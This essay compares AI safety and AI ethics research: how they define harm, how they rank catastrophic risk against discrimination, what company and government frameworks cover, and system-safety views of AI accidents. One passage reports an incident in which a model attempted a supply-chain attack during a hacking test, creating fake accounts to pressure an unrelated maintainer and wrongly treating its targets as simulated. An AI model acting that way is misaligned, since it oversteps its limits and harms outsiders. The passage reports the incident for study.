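Silva and Oduro write that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. They did not measure severity or compare Black communities with other groups, such as women or disabled people. Their counts fit a simpler explanation equally well, that safety researchers write about models and seldom about particular people. More than a third of the safety abstracts described no harm.

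That explanation does not excuse the field. Of the 77 papers that named Black communities, 21 per cent involved research participants and 19 per cent involved deployed systems. Researchers who test models only against benchmarks are unlikely to find the harms that these kinds of studies have documented, whatever their attitudes to race.

The classifications seem fairly reliable. A model from another company agreed with the first on 98 per cent of decisions to keep or drop a paper, and on 85 per cent of judgements about whether an abstract mentioned social harm. One of the study's authors then examined 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96 of them. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed. The author also found that the study had missed some papers that refer to Black people indirectly, for instance as "dark-skinned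 patients".

### Catastrophe is rare as well

In Silva and Oduro's data, only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about the dangers that dominate public debate. Fourteen studied scheming and deception, eleven tested for dangerous capabilities, two dealt with methods for controlling untrusted AI and one with biological risk. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers concerned interpretability, red teaming or alignment training. These results differ from how both critics and safety researchers describe the field.

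The figure understates the work on catastrophe. Each paper has one main topic, and some researchers may study interpretability because they fear losing control of AI. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the research on catastrophic risk appears. Still, the figure weakens the suggestion that conference researchers neglect discrimination *because* they are busy with catastrophe. Most of them work on general techniques that could help with either problem. For example, a method for finding what a model represents internally might expose a hidden plan or a hidden association between a dialect and laziness.

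### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between safety and ethics research by looking at who writes papers together. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They then labelled each author as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people with the same label, significantly more than expected by chance.

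Yet 51 per cent of those authors were mixed. This figure probably overstates how many people work in both fields, because one keyword from the other list was enough to class an author as mixed, but it does not suggest that the fields are completely separate.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was almost as high, at 86.4 per cent, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Almost any research network relies on a small group of prolific authors for its connections, so this result is weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics. Better evidence of separation is that five co-authorship steps connect only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics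 pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

The two studies define safety research differently. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both. Their model labelled 81 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics as ethics, but only 27 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety as safety. It labelled most of the remaining safety papers as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller include work on making any model robust. Under their wider definition, safety and ethics were about the same size over the whole period. The claim that safety grew from almost nothing in 2020 is therefore true only under the narrower definition.

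*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about risks and remedies. Its sample contains 1,770 ethics papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 research organisations and some individual researchers. The sample includes safety work that wasn't presented at conferences, but it leaves out ethics papers from mainstream conferences. By Silva and Oduro's count, those conferences publish two-thirds of ethics papers, so the sample may make the fields look more different than they are.

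One of the researchers read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories. The researchers then repeated the exercise with the two fields' lists combined, so that an ethics paper could receive a safety label and a safety paper could receive an ethics label. Papers in both fields raised concerns about unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, obscure training data, malicious use and systems operating in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

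Ethics and safety researchers both want explanations of how AI systems reach decisions, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want people to be able to hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. If a firm used AI to rank job applicants, an engineer might trace which internal features raise an applicant's rank. A rejected applicant would need something else, such as a plain statement that her years out of work had counted against her and a way to dispute it.

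Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory methods, which involve affected people in the research, are common in ethics research and almost absent from safety research. Safety research also lacks methods for understanding and reducing bias. This agrees with Silva and Oduro's table, and the agreement makes the finding more credible because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their sample differently and used a human reader. However, safety abstracts have grown more similar to ethics abstracts over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain part of this by making all scientific prose more alike.

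They distinguish four ways of handling the divide. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. Disengagement means declining to discuss the differences, often on the grounds of sticking to technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the fields share conferences and committees but divide the labour and never examine how their work fits together. Critical bridging, which they prefer, means stating the disagreements openly and working together on problems that both sides recognise. They admit that this preference may lead them to undervalue confrontation where a compromise would weaken regulation or help a company look responsible.

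### Two company frameworks that mention discrimination

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, legislation now uses companies' frontier safety frameworks as a source and point of reference. If lawmakers build on these frameworks, a company's decision about which harms to cover can influence which harms the law covers.

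*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also identifies NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions to the focus on catastrophe. Their documents are practical examples of safety policies that include discrimination.

NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards of frontier models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. The entry covers bias as well as unlawful discrimination. The framework requires an independent ethics committee to approve any model in its highest general risk class, which includes every frontier model, whether or not anyone has found discrimination. Silva and Oduro's summary incorrectly says that discrimination triggers the committee's review. NVIDIA also said that it was not developing any frontier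 models at the time, so the provision had little immediate effect when the framework came into force in August 2025.

The framework scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with high values for hazards that last, strike suddenly, stay hidden and occur at random. The maximum score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. A hazard that is just as frequent, permanent and hidden but builds up gradually scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 40. If it also follows a uniform pattern instead of striking at random, it scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 1) = 30.

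A hiring model that gradually and consistently shuts out the same kinds of people would score lower on both counts. The formula also omits how many people are harmed and how badly off they already were. It is suited to equipment failures, so it fits technical harm better than structural harm. Simkin and colleagues say that engineers should focus on how hazards compare rather than on their exact scores, but gradual harms still rank lower in that comparison. For testing, they suggest two public benchmarks that check for biased language, but a model can discriminate when ranking applicants without using any.

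Cohere (2025) comes much closer to the invented firm. Its framework rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high when a model summarises résumés for hiring managers. Cohere explains that one person may lose a job opportunity and that, at scale, whole groups may suffer. By contrast, it considers a business customer's staff unlikely to use a model to write malware. It also treats excessive caution as a possible source of discrimination, for example if a model more often refuses to summarise résumés that are not in English.

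The company has a commercial reason for this emphasis. It sells to businesses, which can face discrimination claims but seldom worry about rogue superintelligence. Cohere (2025) said when announcing the framework that it was "not focused on speculative risks". The framework's remedies are mainly technical, such as rebalancing training data and testing outputs. Customers who run a model on their own machines must monitor it themselves, because Cohere cannot see their data. At the invented firm, only the employer would then be able to notice a pattern in the rankings. The framework also refers to discriminatory outcomes for "protected groups", which do not usually include people disadvantaged by which university they attended.

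These two documents show that a company can choose to cover discrimination in a frontier framework. Neither gives a threshold, such as a certain difference in rejection rates, at which the company would have to withhold a model.

### What governments ask safety bodies to do

Official guidance has sometimes treated safety and fairness as parts of one task. In its 2023 risk management framework, the American standards agency NIST calls "highly secure but unfair systems" undesirable and asks organisations to balance such qualities against each other.

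Britain moved the other way in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its founding policy paper had raised concerns about "unaccountable power". The change is better evidence for the critics than any count of abstracts, because the government named bias and deliberately excluded it. But it also made the institute's remit clearer, which gives companies less excuse to present its test results as proof that their models behave well in general.

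The European Union took a middle course in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies may sign the code to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on this list, but developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which can include discrimination.

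Whether a safety review covers discrimination will depend on the developer. METR's sample document for companies, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), includes a commitment to review risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. Its examples include freedom of expression, economic security, concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans, but not discrimination. A company that considered only those examples would review fundamental rights without checking whether its model treats people equally.

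### The case for leaving discrimination to others

Defenders of a narrow scope can reply that safety researchers need not study discrimination because other people already do. Cohere reminds its customers in a footnote that employers must obey discrimination law whether a manager or a model chooses the applicants. In a paper, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee treats algorithmic discrimination as one of two key risks of automated decision systems. The EU's AI Act puts recruitment software in a high-risk category with its own duties, separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

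Specialisation has advantages too. A chemist who can judge whether a model helps with nerve agents may know nothing about employment law, and an institute that tries to cover everything may do all of it badly. Silva and Oduro's figures are also somewhat reassuring. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and the share of papers devoted to ethics did not shrink as safety research expanded. But paper counts do not measure money or political attention, which are what critics mostly accuse safety research of taking.

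The reply works for discrimination that the law forbids and that someone can detect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025), a set of charts from an American think tank, separates harms that civil rights laws prohibit from those that are usually legal but seem unfair. Its hiring examples include a tool that excludes candidates by year of birth, and a filter for living near the workplace that ends up excluding people of colour. A court can easily see what is wrong with the first rule. An employer might defend the second as a sensible way to find punctual staff, and the outcome could vary between legal systems. The invented firm's preference for a few universities would be even harder to challenge.

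Enforcement also sometimes falls on the wrong party. Employment law binds the employer, which may have bought a model it cannot inspect. The developer could examine the model but may never see how the employer uses it. Each can reasonably think that the other should test for discrimination.

Safety measures that themselves discriminate are the hardest case for the defence. If a developer's filter blocks African American English, an outside ethics researcher can document the fault, but the developer's safety team has to retrain the filter. The same is true when safety training protects English speakers far better than Hausa speakers. Here a division of labour becomes what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence, in which problems that lie between two fields can go unaddressed by both. Someone who thinks that discrimination in hiring is a matter for employment lawyers can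 still accept that safety researchers should look for discrimination in their own tools.

### Defining safety by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a much wider change. They ask what researchers *ought* to mean by "AI safety". They judge a definition by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether adopting it would help reduce harm from AI. They prefer their own harm-based definition on both criteria, and it includes social harms such as bias.

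This definition explains what a philosopher asking whether intelligent agents would seek power has in common with an engineer building a detector for unusual inputs. Defining AI safety in terms of catastrophe explains less, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with disaster. When a language model gives out bomb-making instructions or produces hate speech, the cause in both cases is what its training text contained. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject defining safety as a branch of engineering, since that would exclude the arguments about power-seeking and many proposals for governing AI.

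They imagine three research communities to show that their definition would reduce harm. The first chooses its projects and expert advisers purely by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only methods that engineers would recognise. The second and third will sometimes reject a project that would have prevented more harm than the one they chose. The second also has the problem that companies can claim to care about safety, as that community defines it, while resisting effective regulation.

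Someone who fears catastrophe might object that a wider field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would still take priority if it did the most to reduce harm, but would no longer take priority automatically. They suspect that other work would sometimes reduce harm more, but their definition does not depend on that.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's thought experiment favours the wide community by assuming that it picks projects on merit. Real funders have no agreed way to compare a test for biological weapons with a study of biased shortlists, and in a merged field the better-funded topic might push the other aside. Silva and Oduro see this danger, and warn against reading their findings as a reason to absorb race research into safety "on safety's existing terms". Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument gives a good reason not to exclude bias from AI safety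 by definition, but a weaker reason for some of their practical advice, such as that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. Their argument offers no evidence on whether a merged team would prevent more harm than two specialised ones.

Even this wide definition leaves out more than questions about power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that holding people accountable for AI mainly serves justice for those already harmed, which is a different goal from reducing harm. Explaining an automated decision to the person it affected may also be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve the system. New forms of political representation that AI might make possible fall outside the definition too, because they aim at human flourishing.

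At the hypothetical firm, AI safety would cover the harm to applicants who unfairly lose out on jobs. Whether managers alone should decide what makes a good candidate would still be a question of legitimate power. Scrapping the model would prevent it from causing further harm, but the firm might still owe an explanation or compensation to the people the model had already rejected.

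## Whether catastrophe should come before discrimination

Researchers who adopted Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of AI safety would still have to decide which harms to work on first. Many safety researchers would start with catastrophe, and they can do so without thinking discrimination is unimportant.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

The priority argument is that preventing extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines should come first because neither could be undone, whereas people can repeal an unjust law, retrain a biased filter or compensate a rejected applicant. Either catastrophe would also fall on everyone, including the people whom discrimination already harms, and would end their struggle for equality. On this argument, someone who cares about racial justice has as much reason as anyone else to prevent extinction.

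The question became prominent in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the statement that week on Democracy Now!'s broadcast *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. Another guest, Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, described discrimination in medicine and false arrests caused by faulty face recognition. She complained that the mostly white men now raising the alarm had ignored the women who warned of such harms years earlier. Tegmark replied that he strongly supported her points. He compared choosing between the risks to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention, then added that after extinction the other issues would "cease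 to even matter".

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, said in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though those "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark and Hinton as evidence that the field dismisses racism, but they leave out Tegmark's comparison with cancer and the second half of Hinton's sentence. They are right that both men rank extinction as the worse threat, but neither used that ranking to argue for neglecting discrimination.

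Defenders of the priority argument can add that disasters short of extinction usually strike the worst-off first. If a cyberattack shut down electricity and payments for a month, a family with savings and a second home could leave town. Sandy, the sales clerk in Young's story, would have a car but no money for petrol or rent. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) quotes a critic of the field who wrote that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". The critic meant this as a charge of elitism, but if the claim is true, poor people have the most to gain from preventing large disasters. This argument applies better to cyberattacks and pandemics than to a sudden extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike.

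### Whose harm counts as catastrophe

Critics answer that the ranking reflects the lives of the people who make it. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to skip over present discrimination and worry about something "farther off". She was upset that he had not spoken out at Google, especially after the company pushed out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had stayed silent because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, said in the same article that people who fear AI doom are often wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality.

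This may explain why some people hold the view, but not why everyone does. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, replied to Petty that he had worked for years on the social harms of AI, including on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI.

Silva and Oduro ground the objection in Sylvia Wynter's work. In her account, traditional Christian societies defined the human by contrast with the divine. Modern Western thinkers instead contrasted the human with the "subhuman", a category in which they placed Black and Indigenous peoples. They made rationality the mark of a full human being and discredited these peoples' understanding of the world. Europeans used the contrast to justify slavery and colonial rule. Protecting the white bourgeois man's well-being then came to look like protecting everyone's.

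Wynter uses the term "descriptive statement" for such a picture of what a human being is. Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety research works as one, because it determines whose harm counts as catastrophe. If only a threat to the whole species is existential, nothing that happens to Black people alone can qualify. They reply that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic because of what it was used to justify.

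The critics have a good case about the definition of catastrophe. Slavery in the Americas lasted for centuries and destroyed millions of lives, and it would be strange to say it was not a catastrophe because most of humanity survived. Developers do not reserve the term for extinction either. Their frameworks cover weapons that might kill thousands, so they cannot exclude racial harm merely because it spares most people.

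The same reasoning is less effective against the priority argument. Even if racism as a whole has been catastrophic, critics still have to show how much AI adds to it and how much of it AI researchers could prevent. The fear of extinction also doesn't depend on mistaking white men for humanity, since most of the people who would die are neither white nor rich.

Wynter's criticism applies better to definitions of existential risk that include more than death. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, says in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that Nick Bostrom first defined the term by reference to transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing human beings with technology. Under such a definition, humanity could suffer an existential loss by failing to become something many people never wanted to be, so one group's ideal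 would stand for everybody's. But a defender can drop that part of the definition and still want to prevent extinction.

### The charge of eugenic descent

Gebru and Torres argue in a 2024 paper that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the paper on its website in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

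At the Truthdig event, Torres traced transhumanism back to eugenics. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and other people to have fewer. Some of them also imagined going beyond humanity, which became the central idea of transhumanism. From the 1970s, genetic engineering made a second method seem possible, which was to use technology to change individuals directly. Modern transhumanism developed around such technologies in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Gebru linked this history to AI through Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI and, she said, wanted to create posthuman beings.

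They also claim that old prejudices survive in these movements. Torres said that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his writing on race and intelligence. Such examples are troubling, but Torres looked for the worst cases, so they don't show how common these attitudes are.

Gebru and Torres chiefly criticise the builders of AGI, who they say use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Silva and Oduro extend the charge to AI safety research. They have some grounds, because Torres thinks "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want it soon, share one utopian vision. But the two groups disagree about what to do now. Jaiswal (2025) notes in the summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with well-defined purposes instead of AGI. This puts their position closer to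 the doomers' than to the accelerationists'. In March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Even if the critique is right about where AI safety's ideas came from, that would not settle whether the danger is real. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed correlation and regression, statistical methods that researchers now use to expose racial bias. His beliefs are no reason to reject their findings. In the same way, whether people can control a very capable AI system depends on the system and the controls, not on what the first people to worry about it believed.

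The history is a reason to check for inherited assumptions, such as the idea that intelligence is a single quantity for ranking people. But the fear of losing control doesn't depend on that idea, because it requires only that a system could defeat its overseers at particular tasks, such as hacking or persuasion.

The field is also more varied than the acronym suggests. According to Bristow and colleagues, some researchers outside the alignment community agree with those inside it that the charge conflates separate ideas. They also trace the problem of controlling machines to a different source, mid-twentieth-century control theory. Transhumanism does little to explain why Hinton and Bengio, who spent their careers on neural networks, changed their minds shortly before signing the statement. Bengio said that ChatGPT had persuaded him that human-level AI might be only years away.

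Ahmed and colleagues offer a more useful account of how the field holds together. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, says that career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions sustain the community. Members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside academia, these researchers escaped some of its burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

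Agreement on a forecast can be weaker evidence when it comes from a close-knit community. Ten researchers who separately conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent provide more evidence than ten who learned the figure from the same forum, because the second group's agreement is closer to a single estimate. The shared source doesn't show whether that estimate is too high or too low. Ethics researchers also write mostly with one another, so critics should be equally cautious about agreement on their own side.

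### How likely the catastrophe must be

The priority argument compares harms partly by their size and likelihood. In its simplest form:

expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × number of people who would die

About 8 billion people are alive, so a project that cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If it cut the probability by only one in a billion, it would save eight, and correcting a biased medical algorithm might easily save more.

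The calculation changes if it includes people not yet born. With a trillion future people, even the one-in-a-billion reduction is worth 1,000 lives. Gebru recalled someone telling her, more than a decade earlier, that a minuscule chance of extinction by AI outweighed everything else because the future would contain so many people. She found this ridiculous. The argument does have a problem, because a large enough imagined population can make almost any remote danger outrank almost any present suffering.

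Defenders do not need to rely on such tiny probabilities if the danger is substantial. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. Nobody can check that judgement against a track record, because no such outcome has ever happened. The formula also needs the amount by which spending would reduce the risk, rather than its total size, and moving money to a 5 per cent risk would save no one if nobody knew how to reduce it.

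Bristow and colleagues identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the main disagreements between the two sides, but they also find a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, while ethics researchers tend to give extra weight to the people who bear the heaviest burdens. Suppose a health project would save 4,000 disadvantaged patients, and a tenth of the 8,000 people saved by the extinction project are equally disadvantaged. If each disadvantaged life counts three times, the health project scores 12,000 and the extinction project 9,600, so the health project wins although it saves half as many people. Extra weight for the worst-off can therefore reverse a close comparison, but not one in which the numbers differ a thousandfold.

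*Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. It does so against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The principle is a good reason to study extinction even if extinction is unlikely, but it doesn't establish that extinction should come first.

Some critics denied that there was anything to study. A *Washington Post* article of 2023 called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical", and Chowdhury and her colleagues described language models as "spicy autocorrect". An incident in July 2026 makes that position harder to defend. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during a test of hacking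 ability. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The model submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

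This is direct evidence that an AI system can exceed its limits and act against outsiders, though a failed attack on one software project is not evidence that a system could take permanent control. But people who assess that larger danger can now use observed behaviour as well as thought experiments.

### Whether the two efforts compete

In his comparison with cancer and strokes, Tegmark assumes that society has the resources to work on both problems. Critics doubt that it will. Petty said that people in AI ethics had been willing to cooperate, but companies had dismissed them and closed their departments. If attention to extinction takes staff, money or political effort away from work on discrimination, then ranking extinction first means, in practice, choosing to do less about discrimination.

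Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this worry, that alarming news about extinction makes the public care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text, while others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI might do.

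The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, those ratings rose by 0.11, too little to distinguish from no change. Participants generally thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

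This is good evidence against a simple claim about public opinion, but the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both. Critics complain mostly about how funders, companies and legislators divide their resources, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

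Evidence about institutions is mixed. The British government clearly narrowed its institute's remit when it dropped bias, but it did so in favour of security, so fear of extinction may not have been the cause. Companies that cut their ethics teams might have done so to save money even if no one had warned of extinction. At the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, ethics kept its share of papers while safety grew. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers dispute that their side gets more than its share of resources.

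Some policies would serve both causes. Tegmark wants companies to prove that very powerful systems are safe before release, as drug makers must, and a regulator with that authority could also demand tests for discrimination. Bengio argued that, whatever the risk, countries need regulators who can monitor AI and change the rules as it develops. He and Tegmark urged the two sides to work together, and Tegmark warned that quarrels between them help technology lobbyists. Cooperation would ease the competition between the two causes, but a regulator with limited staff would still have to choose which tests to run first.

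### Catastrophe by accumulation

The argument for putting catastrophe first is simplest when catastrophe is a single event, distinct from everyday injustice. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges this view in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). She calls a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, a "decisive" risk. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller harms that together weaken a society. Manipulation may erode trust, surveillance may deter protest, and lost jobs may deepen resentment. A shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as an attack on the power grid, could then cause collapse.

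Bengio made the related point in 2023 that damage to democracy is bad in itself and would also make it harder to deal with existential risk. He compared uncontrolled AI to corporations. Society wants useful goods and services but tells firms to maximise profit within the law, and firms may then exploit loopholes or influence the law itself. The delivery platform that pays its workers as little as they will accept fits this description, so a theorist of misaligned AI and a critic of low pay can be studying the same kind of failure.

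*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Delivery riders, for example, can strike for better pay because the platform cannot deliver without them, but they lose that leverage if machines replace them. A government that draws most of its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each replacement may look sensible to the organisation that makes it, so this is a structural risk in the sense used by Shah and colleagues.

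Such a loss of control would probably begin with people who already have little bargaining power, so researchers studying inequality could notice it early. But the outcome isn't certain, because citizens who can still vote could tax automated firms and share the proceeds, and laws can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kasirzadeh's account is uncertain too, because societies sometimes recover from accumulated damage and nobody knows where the point of collapse would be.

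These theories give people who fear catastrophe a reason to take discrimination seriously, but the critics' main reason is that it is unjust. An applicant whom the invented firm's model unfairly rejects is wronged even if society remains stable. Oppressive societies have often been stable for centuries, and someone who opposed discrimination only because it threatens stability would have had no reason to object to it there.

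## Safety as the work of institutions and communities

If a firm's model unfairly rejects an applicant, she needs someone who can notice the mistake and reverse it. Engineers cannot provide that person by training the model, so some critics look for safety in the institutions that run AI systems or the communities that have to live with them.

### Accidents as failures of control

System safety is a branch of engineering that developed in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nancy Leveson, its best-known theorist, holds that accidents come from inadequate control across a whole system of people, rules and machines. Earlier investigators mostly looked for a broken part or a careless operator. In her model, each level of a system controls the one below and receives feedback from it. A regulator sets rules for an airline, the airline sets procedures for its pilots, the pilots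 fly the plane, and reports of trouble travel back up. If an instruction or a report is missing, wrong or late, people can die even if every part works as specified. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies this model to governments' algorithms.

A component's good record in one system may also be weak evidence that it is safe in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX to regulators by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, a model that passed its developer's tests may still do harm when an employer uses it for hiring.

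Dobbe (2022) writes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that anyone controlling a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, feedback on what is happening, and an understanding of how the process responds. He uses these conditions to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. According to Dobbe, the risk classification system that contributed to the scandal relied on illegitimate information, had no safeguards, and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars.

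### Looking again at AI accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system whose designer intended something else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared such definitions with real failures. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car could not recognise a truck crossing its path, and the driver, who could have overridden the system, did nothing. An override is a poor control if the driver has stopped watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that he had relied too heavily on the automation and that Tesla's way of checking his attention was ineffective.

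The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a human supervisor, who was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe write that the National Transportation Safety Board named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe's 2022 account is more exact, saying that the board named the driver's conduct as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing to it. Under a system safety approach, investigators can still hold the driver responsible, but they should also ask why nobody at Uber noticed that its drivers had stopped paying attention.

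Doctors' judgement can keep an unreliable AI system from harming patients, as it did with IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool for cancer treatment. Privacy law barred the tool from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe report that no doctor was confident enough to use it on real patients, so the hospital wasted its money but the tool did no harm.

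In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) objects that the report defines safety mainly by a model's outputs and so confuses safety with reliability. An accurate face recognition system can reliably help a malicious user persecute a minority, but a wrong weather forecast seldom endangers a plane, because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

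Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where people will use it. This seems too strong, since a model that refuses to help with nerve agents removes one danger in almost any setting. He is more convincing about harms that vary from place to place, such as unfair rejection, and in his advice that people doing safety-critical work should often choose a simpler system built for the purpose.

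### A hiring tool analysed by its hazards

Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Analysts applying this definition to the invented firm would first have to agree on the losses they want to prevent. Suppose they agree that one such loss is a capable person missing out on a job because of something irrelevant to the work. The hazard is that the firm rejects people on their rank alone, while nobody who could reverse the decision knows the reason for it. In a year with few applicants, recruiters may read every file and catch the mistakes. In a recession, a thousand people apply for twenty jobs and recruiters open only the top hundred files.

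Dobbe's four conditions help to show what is missing:

| Condition | At the firm now | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hire people who resemble successful staff | The same, but never reject anyone for a reason unrelated to the work |
| Power to act | Recruiters may overrule the model but lack the time | Recruiters have the time, and a named manager can suspend the model |
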